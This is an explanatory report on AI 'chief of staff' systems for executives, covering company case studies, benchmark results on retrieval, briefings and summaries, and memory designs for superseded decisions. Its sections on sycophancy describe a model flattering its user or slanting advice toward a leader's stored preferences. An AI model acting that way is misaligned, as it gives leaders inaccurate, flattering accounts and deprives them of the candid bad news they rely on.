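# What AI chiefs of staff can do for decision-makers and where they mislead them

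## What is an AI chief of staff, and how does it differ from a chatbot?

A chief of staff is an aide who helps one leader with everything that leader is responsible for. The aide sorts the day's messages and reports, prepares decisions, checks that people carried them out, and tells the leader things that others would rather withhold. An AI chief of staff is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to do part of this work. It keeps a lasting memory, reads an organisation's messages, documents and past decisions, and briefs or advises the leader.

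### The human job

The chief of staff role took its modern shape in the armies of the Napoleonic era and then moved into politics, according to The Business Times' *The six-figure hire is becoming indispensable to America's CEOs*. Companies adopted it late but are now hiring quickly. The data firm Live Data Technologies found that the number of people in North America with the title has more than tripled since 2021. Depending on the boss, a chief of staff may take notes in a meeting, write a speech, help the company enter a new market or visit a factory to see how things are going. Employers mostly fill the post from inside because it requires close knowledge of how their organisation gets things done. A language model doesn't have that knowledge when its developer releases it, and most of the engineering in an AI chief of staff goes into supplying it.

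The Business Times says that software might take over the more routine functions, but that judgement, communication and influence are hard to automate. Candour is also hard to automate. Saj Cherian, who was chief of staff to the founder of the sports retailer Fanatics, told the newspaper that anyone in the job must give the chief executive an honest opinion, even an unwelcome one. Cherian also thought personal chemistry was vital, which suggests that candour depends on a relationship as much as on information.

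Julio Ottino and Uzzi (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, distinguish two kinds of friction at stake when a program replaces staff. Coordination friction is the time and effort spent on scheduling, approvals, paperwork and reconciling data, and few would miss it. Cognitive friction comes from people disagreeing about the same evidence. When information passes through several layers of staff to reach a chief executive, each layer adds delay, but someone along the way may question the premise or point out that the company tried the same thing three years ago. A program with a good memory could plausibly supply that reminder, but it is much less clear whether it would question the premise.

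### Language models, agents and retrieval

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it is given, so it continues a question with an answer. It can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which includes the instructions, the question, the conversation so far and any documents supplied. Beyond that, it has general knowledge from its training, which for most organisations will not include internal matters such as last year's budget meeting.

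Even a large context window can't hold a decade of company email, so developers use retrieval. Software searches the stored documents for the few that best match the question and places them in the context window before the model answers. The model can't use any document the search missed.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as search, mail or code, that takes several steps towards a goal. Paul (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, draws the usual contrast between chatbots, which answer queries, and agents, which developers want to carry out tasks such as booking travel or creating an app. In an office, an agent asked "Which suppliers are late?" might search the order system, open the contracts, compare the dates and draft a letter to the supplier furthest behind schedule.

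Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, or flatter them, even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice less sound. It is a nuisance in any chatbot, but in an AI chief of staff it undermines the purpose of the job, because a human chief of staff has a duty to bring bad news.

### Memory, access and initiative

Three properties separate an AI chief of staff from a plain chatbot.

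Persistent memory is information that the system keeps between sessions and feeds back to the model later. A plain chatbot begins every conversation with an empty context window, so a leader who explained the company's debts on Monday has to explain them again on Tuesday. In most designs, adding memory does not change the model itself; the system stores text and returns it to the context window when it seems relevant. The software company Asana told ITPro's *Asana wants every enterprise to have an AI ‘chief of staff’* that most agents "aren't onboarded with the context of how their teams operate, prior decisions" or priorities. Asana sells a remedy, but the problem it describes follows from how language models work.

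Standing access means that the program may search the organisation's mail, calendars, documents and meeting transcripts whenever it needs to, without the leader picking out files for it. This is convenient, but the search software then selects the evidence and the leader sees the result, whereas a leader who pastes three documents into a chatbot knows which three they were. The access must be broad to be useful, and for a chief executive it includes sensitive material. In TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about Meta's proposed CEO AI agent*, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and head of information security at the software firm Ivanti, listed attorney-client privilege, non-disclosure agreements and securities regulations among the constraints on a chief executive's inbox.

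Initiative is the ability to raise a matter that nobody asked about. A chatbot waits for a question, but an agent with initiative can be started by something as simple as a timer, an incoming message or a missed deadline. *Asana launches AI 'chief of staff' to keep projects on track* (2026) describes a commercial example, Asana's Dash, which draws on project records, email, calendar and team messages to alert users when a project runs into problems and recommend what to do next. A program with initiative also has some influence over the leader's agenda, because a leader who comes to rely on alerts may stop checking areas where there has been no alert.

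### One question, two answers

Suppose the head of an invented software company with 400 employees types: "Should we reopen the Berlin office?"

A plain chatbot has only those six words and its training data about Berlin, offices and companies. It has no record of why the office closed. It will probably produce a competent list of considerations (rent, the supply of engineers, German employment law, the distance to customers) and a request for more detail. The list's weakness is that it would suit almost any company, but the leader can check it against common sense.

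An AI chief of staff first searches the records, where it might find four documents. A board paper from March 2024 recommended closing the office because half the desks were empty and the rent was €600,000 a year. The minutes of that meeting show that the board agreed to reconsider if annual sales in Germany passed €5 million. Last month's sales report puts them at €5.4 million. In an email from the spring, the head of engineering warned that several Berlin staff, who now work from home, would resign rather than return to an office. The program can then answer that the board closed the office because of its cost and set a condition for reopening, that sales have met the condition, that the rent figure is out of date, and that the leader should speak to the head of engineering before taking the matter to the board. If the program can act without being asked, it could have reported all this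 in the week when sales passed €5 million.

The second answer is far more useful but harder to check. It is right only if the search found the relevant papers, no later decision replaced the one from March 2024, and cost was the real reason for the closure, not just the one given in the board paper. A program that stores a user's views can also be sycophantic about them. If its memory includes the fact that this leader has always regretted leaving Berlin, it may slant its answer to fit that regret.

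### A difference of degree

The plain chatbot in this comparison is becoming rare. Consumer chatbots now have memory too, and the newest consumer products have much of the other two properties. Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* describes an agent for the general public that has its own computer, works around the clock and can be connected to a user's email and messages. Meta includes enough free computing for ordinary users to keep it busy. A small-business owner who connected Muse to the firm's email would have something close to an AI chief of staff. So would a leader who uploaded the right board papers to a chatbot every morning, though without the alerts.

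So it makes more sense to ask how much memory, access and initiative a system has than which category it belongs to. An AI chief of staff still differs from a personal agent in whose records it reads. A personal agent mostly reads its owner's correspondence, while an AI chief of staff reads what colleagues wrote, often to one another and without the leader in mind, and reports on it to the leader, who can promote or dismiss them.

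The label "AI chief of staff" is an unreliable guide to what a tool can do. Meta employees use an internal tool called Second Brain, which indexes project documents and answers questions about them. Its introduction to staff described it as "meant to be like an AI chief of staff", according to eWeek's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent to Help Lead Meta*, but nothing in this account suggests that it acts without being asked. A second Meta tool, My Claw, does not carry the label but is closer to a chief of staff in one respect, because it can search a user's chat logs and work files and then contact colleagues, or their agents, on the user's behalf.

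An AI chief of staff informs a leader about the organisation. This also distinguishes it from programs that imitate a leader, which inform the organisation about that leader. The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026) reports on an animated character, trained on Zuckerberg's manner and public statements, that could talk to employees in his place.

### Who uses one

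The business press repeatedly discusses four cases: Weber Shandwick, Asana, Coinbase and Meta. Public information about them comes largely from the executives involved, some of whom sell related products or advice, and in Meta's case from an unnamed source. No published account includes an outside measurement of how good the briefings are.

*Agentic brains and 'digital gardeners'* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025) gives the fullest description of an AI chief of staff, one built for Jim O'Leary, who runs the North American business of the communications agency Weber Shandwick. O'Leary says he asked his team for "a digital version of my brain". The team first interviewed him about everything he did between getting up and going to bed. They broke the day into small tasks and sorted these into tasks to automate fully, tasks for custom-made agents and tasks that ordinary software could handle. The system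 goes through his email, takes notes in meetings, drafts memos and sends him news of competitors. It also reads the material people send him before meetings and suggests points to explore. One of its agents is a version of O'Leary himself, built to challenge him.

O'Leary also likened the system to "my own miniature large language model", but nothing he lists would require training a new model. Agents working from a store of selected documents would be enough. The saving of an hour or two a day is his own estimate, and he had a professional reason to want an impressive system, since he advises other chief executives on the subject. His office gained a person rather than shrinking, a detail that is more credible because it cuts against the sales pitch. He calls her a digital gardener, and her whole job is to maintain the agents and replace outdated knowledge. She also loads in his best speeches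 and presentations and takes out the older examples. That makes sense for a program that drafts speeches, but it would be a poor habit for one that advises on decisions, because the failures are often what a leader most needs to remember.

Dan Rogers, the chief executive of Asana, divides the work of a chief of staff among several agents. Hindustan Times' *US tech CEO uses AI agents to manage emails*, which summarises a Business Insider report, says that he consults three of them each morning. One looks for urgent messages in his inbox, another compares his calendar with his priorities, and the third searches meeting transcripts for commitments and updates the relevant tasks. Other agents watch for late renewals and customer complaints, report on sales, and track engineering capacity. The agent that follows competitors exchanges findings with one belonging to Asana's chief product officer.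 It first sent Rogers irrelevant updates, and he had to refine its instructions. In this account, the agents clearly have access to records and act with some initiative, but the article does not mention any shared memory. Rogers's use of agents also helps demonstrate his company's products, since Asana markets Dash to its customers as "an AI Chief of Staff".

Less is public about Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange. By January 2026 it reportedly had an internal model connected to the company's messages and documents. That is standing access, but it doesn't establish how much the model remembers or whether it ever offers information unprompted. According to *Brian Armstrong Runs 1,200 AI Agents at Coinbase*, from the sponsored newsletter The AI Corner, the chief executive now says that the company runs on 1,200 full-time agents. That number is hard to interpret because people differ on what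 counts as an agent rather than an automated script, and it doesn't show whether any of the agents brief Armstrong himself.

Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block explains the reasoning behind this kind of design more clearly in Sequoia Capital's *Jack Dorsey*. He says that because his staff work remotely, everything they do leaves a trace in a message, an email, a piece of code, a document or a recorded meeting. Companies have relied on managers to carry that information up and down the hierarchy. Dorsey would instead give a model access to these traces and let anyone, himself included, "have a conversation with the company". He describes this as something Block can do, but does not report that it has a working system. The plan also depends heavily on the assumption that everything important leaves a trace.

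Meta's case is the most famous but is supported by the thinnest evidence. On 22 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg was building a "CEO agent" to help him with his job. It cited one source familiar with the project, who said the agent was already finding answers that Zuckerberg would normally have gone through layers of people to get (PYMNTS, *Meta’s Zuckerberg Creating a CEO Agent to Help With His Job*, 2026). Two days later, Fortune (2026) noted that details were scarce and the tool was still in development. Meta did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment. In April, a Financial Times article republished in The Irish Times still described a project to build the agent, and gave quick retrieval of information as an example of its use.

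On this evidence, the agent has access to internal information and answers questions. Little evidence supports claims that it does more. TechTarget first describes the agent, correctly, as a retrieval tool that makes no decisions, but later treats the concept as a system that would make important decisions without human involvement. When Ottino and Uzzi wrote in September that Zuckerberg "has been using" the agent, they went only slightly beyond what the Journal's source had claimed six months earlier.

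The news since then concerns Meta's agents in general. The company had planned a reorganisation in which agents would take over much of its employees' daily work. Paul reports that in May Zuckerberg called off planning for a second wave of job cuts, when internal data suggested that the agents were not delivering the productivity gains the company had hoped for. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a digest of the same Reuters investigation, reports that code changes to internal platforms rose by 220% in a year, while changes that reached Meta's users rose by 36%. These figures are about software development and bear only loosely on briefing a chief executive, but they are a reminder that more output from agents need not mean more results. Wheatley (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast*, reported on 2 July that progress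 had fallen short of Zuckerberg's hopes. He told employees that he expected an improvement within three to six months, or between October 2026 and January 2027.

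## Which of a chief of staff's routine duties does it perform dependably?

Researchers have studied several of an AI chief of staff's duties separately, with uneven results. Assistants save people time on email and drafting. Researchers have measured accuracy most carefully for finding figures in a large archive, where the best agents still get at least a third of the hard questions wrong. For meeting summaries and lists of commitments, researchers have mostly measured how people spend their time, not whether the summaries and lists were right.

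### Sorting mail

An agent that sorts mail reads new messages, flags those that need a reply, summarises long exchanges and answers questions about them. The best evidence that this helps comes from a randomised trial. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms at various times between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside the email, meeting and document programs they already used. The researchers compared the two groups' activity logs over six months.

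Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. That average includes people who rarely or never used it: participants used Copilot in 41% of the weeks on average, and one in ten never did. For those who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving is 3.6 hours, or 31% of the 11.7 hours a week that the average worker had previously spent on email. This estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time, because it is calculated as if only regular users did. Three of the study's four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The saving may have grown since the study, because the models behind Copilot in 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than today's.

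The trial could not count the important messages people overlooked, because its logs recorded when people opened their mail but not what it contained. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that workers with Copilot spent half an hour less each week reading email but replied to as many conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat faster. If they had been missing many requests, they would probably have replied to fewer conversations. But equal totals can't rule out one missed letter from a regulator, which may matter more to a leader than the time saved.

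A false alarm is easy to notice, as when Dan Rogers's agent at Asana sent him irrelevant news about competitors, but an overlooked message doesn't appear in the morning's list. The leader learns of it when the sender complains, or by occasionally reading some of the mail that the agent ranked as unimportant.

### Drafting

The agent drafts memos, replies and speeches from a request and sometimes source documents. Dillon and colleagues found suggestive evidence that workers who took up Copilot completed their documents 5% to 25% faster, and the companion report puts the gain at 12%. Neither figure measures the quality of the documents.

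Drafting is probably the easiest duty to supervise. The leader reads the whole draft before anyone else does and knows what it was supposed to say, so a wrong tone or a missing argument stands out. Factual errors don't stand out in a well-written paragraph, so anyone who signs a letter that mentions last year's margin has to check the figure at its source.

### Finding and calculating figures

Suppose a leader asks how much the company spent on outside lawyers in each of the last five years. The agent has to find the right files, locate the right table in each, read the right row and column, check whether a later document revised the figure, and do the arithmetic. A mistake at any step can make the answer wrong. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Simple software can mark the responses because each answer is usually a number.

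The data-software company Databricks built one of the hardest tests. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) contains 133 questions about US Treasury Bulletins, an archive of 89,000 pages spanning nearly a century. The tables have nested headings, changing units and extensive footnotes, and later issues often revise earlier numbers. Everything before 1996 is scanned from paper. Leading models correctly answered fewer than 5% of the questions from their training alone and fewer than 12% with web access. When given the archive, agents using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 34.1% in March 2026.

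Newer models soon did better. In May, OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reported a score of 50% for GPT-5.5. Bozhinov, in *Our data engine outperforms frontier models in grounded reasoning*, puts Claude Fable 5 at 57.9% and the product of Bozhinov's own company, Parsewise, at 58.7%. Bozhinov also disputes 15 of the 133 official answers and raises Parsewise's score to 69.9% by counting all 15 in its favour. A vendor has an obvious interest in that correction, though answer keys do contain mistakes. A difference of a few points between two products means little on 133 questions.

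Part of this improvement may have been specific to one archive. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a second test designed to check this, with 90 questions on about 120,000 pages of Treasury accounts going back to 1793. Each question draws on 6.7 documents on average, compared with about two in the old test. Four agents with recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 37.5%. The same four models averaged 52.8% inside Genie, a Databricks product that first converts the pages into clean text, and the best academic team in a competition reached 63.3%. Databricks sells Genie, so the size of that gain needs outside confirmation. Still, the result suggests that an AI chief of staff should not be judged by the name of its model alone, because the software that prepares the documents can matter as much.

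The most recent results are from October. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents 70 questions, three times each, about 1,435 scanned Treasury volumes stored in a replica of the file-storage service Dropbox. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right number 64.8% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 60.0%, a gap that could be chance. The weakest agent scored 16.7%. The researchers work for the company that makes the replica, and their method of choosing questions favoured faint, hard-to-read figures.

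About three quarters of the failed attempts gave a wrong number, and most of the rest gave none. More than a quarter of the wrong numbers differed from the right one in a single digit. One question asked for the balance of the states' unemployment accounts in June 1945, which was $6,679,298,407.45. In 16 of 30 attempts, the agent read a faint 8 as a 6 and answered $6,679,296,407.45. An error of $2,000 is harmless in a balance of nearly $7 billion, but the agent could as easily misread the first digit, and the answer would look just as precise.

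Asking an agent again is a poor way to catch wrong numbers. Tambi and colleagues found 72 cases in which an agent gave the same wrong number all three times it was asked a question. Asking a different agent isn't much better, since 62% of the wrong numbers came from more than one agent, and a majority vote across all attempts would have got at most 50 of the 70 questions right. The totals printed on the page were a better check, but the agents didn't always act on them. In 30 failed replies, the agent reported the misprinted figure even though its own arithmetic indicated the right answer. A person opening the cited page and adding up the column is therefore a more useful check. Misread digits affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones, so they are less of a risk for companies whose records have always been digital.

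Models still have difficulty when the documents are clean text. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 362 questions that require evidence from several files. The files came from a collection of 9,664 real documents, converted to plain text, from eight professional fields including law, finance and health care. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 59.4% of the questions correctly. On a sample of 40 questions, graduate researchers with a text editor and a search function scored 82.5%, while the best model scored 60.0%. The models' most common failures were skipping a document they needed, taking the wrong value from the right document, and ignoring a condition in the question. Among the stronger models, invented answers and forgotten findings affected fewer than 12% of questions.

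In AGORA, each agent normally searched only the collection for one field. When the researchers merged the collections into a single archive, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 38.5%. An AI chief of staff with access to everything in the company also has to search across many subjects at once, so its developer might get better answers by narrowing the search first.

The scores are less bleak than they look, because Guo and colleagues threw out every question that three test models all answered correctly. Two other models later solved 92% and 95% of a sample of the rejected questions. Ordinary lookups are therefore much safer than a headline score of 59% suggests. In the Era by Eon test, agents that could run code also answered most of the fully specified questions. The trouble for a leader is that answers to easy and hard questions sound equally confident.

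### Preparing briefings

A briefing has no single right answer, because the agent has to decide which facts in the records the leader needs before a meeting or decision. The consultancy BCG reviewed public statements by 15 well-known chief executives and found that condensing large amounts of information into briefings was one of their common uses of AI.

*DRBench* (2025), by researchers at the software company ServiceNow and several Canadian universities, tests something close to this duty with 100 research tasks set in invented companies. In one, the agent must work out how a grocery chain can use a food-safety regulation to strengthen customers' trust. The researchers placed relevant facts in emails, chats, slides and spreadsheets, along with plausible but irrelevant ones called distractors, and filled the rest of each file with padding. They counted how many relevant facts and how many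 distractors the agent included in its report.

The main agents kept more than 90% of the distractors out of their reports but missed most of the relevant facts. OpenAI's Deep Research with GPT-5 did best, finding 42% of them, but it received the files directly. ServiceNow's own agent, which had to look for the files in the company's applications, found at most 37%. The reports nevertheless read well. A language model that graded them for depth, coherence and completeness gave the OpenAI agent's work 93 out of 100.

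The 42% may not reflect current error rates, because the models date from 2025 and the results include no newer ones. The marking was also strict. A statement that 85% of transactions were linked to loyalty accounts failed because it left out "as of Q2 2024". The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, since a report that includes almost nothing from the files will also avoid the distractors. But the ServiceNow agent with GPT-5 did filter out distractors, since it reported about 37% of the relevant facts and 7% of the distractors.

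Later models will probably also produce briefings that are well written but incomplete. A leader can see that a briefing is badly organised, but nothing on the page shows what it omits. In the grocery task, the regulation wasn't in the company's files, and the agents searched online for general food safety advice but not for the regulation by name. A reader who didn't already know what the regulation required would have had no reason to complain. The most practical check is to show the briefing to someone who knows the subject and ask what is missing.

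Senior people have to spend time on that check. McKinsey, another consultancy, describes a strategy team that used AI to cut five weeks of financial analysis to less than two days, according to The Tribune's *AI-generated analysis may slow strategic decisions without human oversight*. Executives still had to understand the data and assumptions behind the analysis, and McKinsey warns that a growing volume of such work can slow decisions.

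### Meetings and commitments

An agent can produce a summary and a list of follow-up items from a meeting transcript. This was the most popular part of Copilot in the trial, yet the hours people spent in meetings did not change. Dillon and colleagues point out that a worker can change her email habits alone but needs her colleagues' cooperation to change meetings, and the median participant had only one close colleague with a licence. The unchanged hours are therefore weak evidence against the summaries. The trial also provides no evidence that the summaries are accurate, because the researchers never saw them.

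In meeting summaries, the errors to expect are crediting a remark to the wrong person and recording a tentative suggestion as a decision. Anyone who attended can spot these quickly, but a leader who relied on the summary instead of attending can't, and summaries are largely meant to let leaders skip meetings. Having participants correct the summary before the leader relies on it would catch most of these errors.

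Tracking commitments is harder than summarising. The agent has to establish who promised what and by when, then check later messages that may show the work is finished or the deadline has moved. Rogers describes his own agent for this but gives no error rate. The document tests suggest where such an agent would go wrong. Weaker models in DRBench often kept a number but dropped its date, and a promise without its date is of little use for tracking. The common failure in AGORA was skipping a file, and the skipped file might be the one that records a deadline extension.

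The person named in a wrong entry on the list will usually object and get it corrected, but a promise that never reached the list is easy to forget, especially for the person who made it.

### McKinsey's "executive AI" case

One published case covers the whole set of duties. McKinsey uses the term "executive AI" for a system that uses a leader's documents, emails and meeting notes to record how that leader decides, and then helps staff prepare matters for decision. The Tribune's *AI can help companies preserve CEO decision-making expertise, improve organisational efficiency* describes McKinsey's example, a company whose chief executive had attended 1,800 meetings in the previous year, about seven every working day. Nearly 500 of them ended without a decision and needed a follow-up. Within a few months of adopting the system, the company had 30% more decisions ready for approval when first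 presented, and staff referred far fewer matters to the chief executive.

This is a consultancy's report about its own work, and it has no control group. The press accounts, including one in Asianet Newsable from the same agency copy, give no starting number for the 30% and don't explain who judged a decision to be ready. The improvement could also have come from the roughly 100 reusable documents the company produced to set out the leadership's standards, most of which nobody had written down before. Employees who can read what their chief executive expects will bring better proposals, whether or not an AI system delivers the document. The case makes it plausible that better preparation saves meetings, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI.

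### The duties compared

In this table, strength of evidence means how directly studies have measured a duty, not how well the agent performs it. The evidence is strongest for work with figures, but much of it shows the agent performing poorly.

| Duty | Strength of evidence | Typical error | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and calculating figures | Strong on accuracy: several benchmarks, with the best agents at roughly 60% to 65% on hard questions | A plausible wrong number, or a value from the wrong document | Moderate: open the cited page and redo the sum |
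| Sorting mail | Strong on time saved, from a randomised trial; weak on accuracy | An important message left unflagged | Easy for false alarms, hard for omissions |
| Preparing briefings | Moderate: invented companies and 2025 models, which found at most 42% of the relevant facts | A missing fact in a well-written report | Hard without someone who knows the subject |
| Drafting | Moderate on time saved; weak on quality | A wrong fact in fluent prose | Easy for tone and argument; facts require the source |
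| Summarising meetings | Weak: heavy use, no change in meeting hours, no measure of accuracy in the trial | A suggestion recorded as a decision | Easy for those who attended, hard for a leader who didn't |
| Tracking commitments | Weak: users' own accounts and inference from document tests | A missed promise or an outdated deadline | Easy for entries on the list, hard for missing ones |

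## How does it store past decisions, and how accurately does it recall them?

An agent can find a genuine document, quote it correctly and still be wrong if a later document has replaced it. People in organisations rarely edit an old decision. They write a new memo and leave the old one in its folder unchanged, so a search program has little to distinguish the superseded decision from the current one. Whether an AI chief of staff can tell them apart depends partly on the model and partly on what it saved to memory when each document arrived.

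### Why an organisation's memory is harder than one user's

A chatbot that remembers a single user can follow the rule that her latest statement replaces earlier ones. If she mentions in May that she has moved from Paris to Lyon, the program can update her home city. *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) explains why this rule fails in an organisation, where many people with different levels of authority write independently of one another in emails, tickets, meeting notes and shared documents. A proposal from October, for example, does not cancel a board decision from September.

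Documents can also conflict when none of them is out of date. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks invoices. One procedure lets it accept price differences below €250 from preferred suppliers. A separate policy sends every difference involving medical equipment to compliance review, whatever the amount, and a single plant may have its own lower threshold. The agent has to identify which rule covers each invoice, and someone in the company needs the authority to change each rule.

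Yehia and colleagues tested their own memory system, Mem++, on memory for a single user and for a company. With the same answering model in both tests, it correctly answered 89.9% of questions about facts the user had updated, but scored 67.7 out of 100 on superseded decisions in the company's records. The tests use different texts and scoring, so the results are only roughly comparable. Memory for a single user can also be unreliable. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, a company's account of its own test, reports that the strongest systems scored only in the low 20s out of 100 when the information was spread over three months.

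### One policy, three documents

Yehia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a policy that a company sets in March, revises in June and reverses in September. Suppose the policy concerns travel. In March the finance director announces that trips costing more than €500 need her approval. A June memo raises the limit to €1,000 because sales staff have been losing meetings while waiting for approval. A September memo puts it back to €500 because travel spending has gone over budget. In November the chief executive asks the agent, "What applied in July, and why did it change?"

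The full answer is that the limit was €1,000. It had gone up in June because of the lost meetings, and it came down in September because of the overspending. How likely the agent is to give this full answer depends on which of five designs it uses.

The simplest design puts the whole record in the context window along with the question. All three memos are there with their dates and reasons. The record has to fit in the window, and the model has to pick the memos out of everything else the company has written. The company also pays for the model to read the entire record every time someone asks a question.

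Plain retrieval cuts the record into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This keeps the original wording, but the three memos are about the same subject, so they match the question almost equally well. The model can work out the answer if it receives all three with their dates, but if it receives only the September memo, it will probably answer €500. Cutting up a document can also separate a decision from the paragraph that explains it.

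Mem0, a widely used memory system, uses a language model to extract short facts from each new text and compare them with similar facts already stored. It then adds a fact, updates or deletes an old one, or makes no change. In March it stores the €500 limit, in June it changes this to €1,000, and in September it changes it back. In November the store has the correct current limit but no record that it was €1,000 in July. The same mechanism can replace an approved decision with somebody's later proposal.

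Zep also extracts facts, but it keeps the old ones. It stores each fact as a link in a graph, a network of people and things, and records the period during which the fact held. When the June memo arrives, Zep records that the €500 limit has ended and the €1,000 limit has begun. In September, it records the end of the €1,000 limit. Zep can therefore answer the first half of the question directly. The second half is harder because Zep keeps the facts but not the memos. Yehia and colleagues argue that reasons, conditions and approvals don't fit into a link between two things, so they tend not to be stored.

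Mem++ stores every document whole, with its date and, where known, its author. No language model rewrites the documents before they are stored. The answering model chooses between versions only when someone asks a question. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer design that goes further in the same direction. The agent organises its memory as linked documents, decides for itself what to search and read, and can follow the links back to the original evidence.

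### How Mem++ chooses what the model reads

Mem++ begins with a date filter. If the question carries a date, written θ, the program searches only this set of documents:

S(θ) = { r : r is active and t(r) ≤ θ }

Here r is a stored document and t(r) is its date. A document stays active, even if superseded, unless an optional clean-up step has archived it. For the travel question, θ is 31 July, so the September memo drops out before ranking and can't mislead the model about July.

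The filter also excludes undated documents from the results of any dated question. The chief executive's question has two parts with different dates, and the filter removes the memo needed for the second. With θ set to July, the agent can find out why the limit went up in June but not why it came down in September. It would need a second search without the date filter to find that memo.

Next, Mem++ ranks the remaining documents in three lists: by matching words, by matching author names and by similarity of meaning. It merges the lists with a formula called weighted reciprocal rank fusion:

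RRF(r) = w₁/(γ + rank₁(r)) + w₂/(γ + rank₂(r)) + w₃/(γ + rank₃(r))

The formula uses ranks rather than the searches' own scores, which would be on different scales. Ranks start at 0 for the best match, and a document missing from a list gets no points from that list. The constant γ is 60. In the test on company records, the weights were 1 for words, 1 for authors and 4 for meaning.

Suppose three documents pass the filter, and none matches on author. The keyword search ranks the March policy first because the policy uses the same terms as the question, while the search by meaning ranks the June memo first.

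| Document | Word rank | Meaning rank | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June memo | 2 | 0 | 1/62 + 4/60 | 0.0828 |
| March policy | 0 | 1 | 1/60 + 4/61 | 0.0822 |
| April email complaining about approvals | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 4/62 | 0.0809 |

The June memo ranks first only because the formula gives similarity in meaning four times the weight of matching words. With equal weights, the March policy would rank first, by 0.0331 to 0.0328. The order hardly matters here, since Mem++ returns up to 50 documents and the model would receive both. The formula doesn't measure which version was in force, so the model has to use the dates to work out that the June memo came after the March policy.

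Of the 50 places, 47 go to the highest-scoring documents and the other three go to the most recent of the remaining matches, in case a late revision ranked too low.

### The results on OrgMemBench

Jack Gardner's OrgMemBench is a test built for this problem. Yehia and colleagues used its medium-sized version, which asks 73 questions about 443 dated documents covering 18 months at one invented organisation. The documents form 157 threads, where later decisions revise earlier ones. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, marked each answer against a list of expected points and gave partial credit. The table shows the scores out of 100 when gpt-4.1-mini wrote the answers. A-Mem stores linked notes and revises them, and gbrain is an open-source system that searches a store extracted from the documents.

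| Type of question (number) | Full context | Plain retrieval | Mem0 | Zep | A-Mem | gbrain | Mem++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded decisions (15) | 0.0 | 66.1 | 40.8 | 31.4 | 58.3 | 54.8 | 67.7 |
| Provenance of a decision (15) | 27.5 | 79.7 | 55.0 | 42.5 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| When a fact held and when someone recorded it (7) | 0.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 23.0 | 43.6 | 30.3 | 50.0 |
| The state of the record on a past date (15) | 33.0 | 40.9 | 25.1 | 76.8 | 36.5 | 48.5 | 83.0 |
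| Chains of justification (15) | 22.7 | 19.6 | 14.4 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 22.7 | 21.5 |
| Contradictions (6) | 8.3 | 75.4 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 22.9 | 47.2 |
| Overall (73) | 17.8 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.2 | 57.6 |

Mem++ scores highest overall, but it beats plain retrieval by about two questions out of 73. Its lead comes entirely from the 15 questions about the state of the record on a past date, the kind an auditor would ask. Only those questions carried a date for the filter to use. On the other 58, plain retrieval leads by 58.6 to 51.0. When gpt-4o-mini writes the answers, Mem++ again leads overall, by 44.2 to 43.4, but trails by 37.9 to 40.3 on the other 58. The test therefore supports the date filter much better than it supports Mem++ as a whole. Yehia and colleagues don't report results for plain retrieval with a date filter, the comparison a buyer would most want to see.

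The evidence against extracting facts is stronger, because Mem0 and Zep scored well below plain retrieval overall with both models. Zep's dated graph worked as designed on questions about a past date, scoring 76.8, but it scored only 31.4 on superseded decisions.

On questions about contradictions, plain retrieval scored 75.4 and Mem++ scored 47.2. There are only six of these questions, and Yehia and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible cause is that Mem++ used a smaller embedding model than its rivals and computed each embedding from only the first 256 words or word fragments of a document. That is about half of a typical document in this collection, so the search by meaning could easily miss a conflict near the end. The word search helped little. It required a document to contain every search term, and removing it changed the score by 0.2 points in a later test.

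The full-context score of 17.8 comes from a model that saw only part of the record, because the benchmark passes it just the first 40,000 characters. That is around 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 4% of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the full record for each question. The model apparently never saw most of the documents, so its zero on superseded decisions is unsurprising. Yehia and colleagues read the 17.8 roughly as proof that giving a model the whole record doesn't work, but these results provide almost no evidence of how a model would do if it received all of it.

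The same limit affected Mem++, so only about 19 of its 50 documents reached the model. The three places reserved for recent documents were at the end of the list, so they had no effect.

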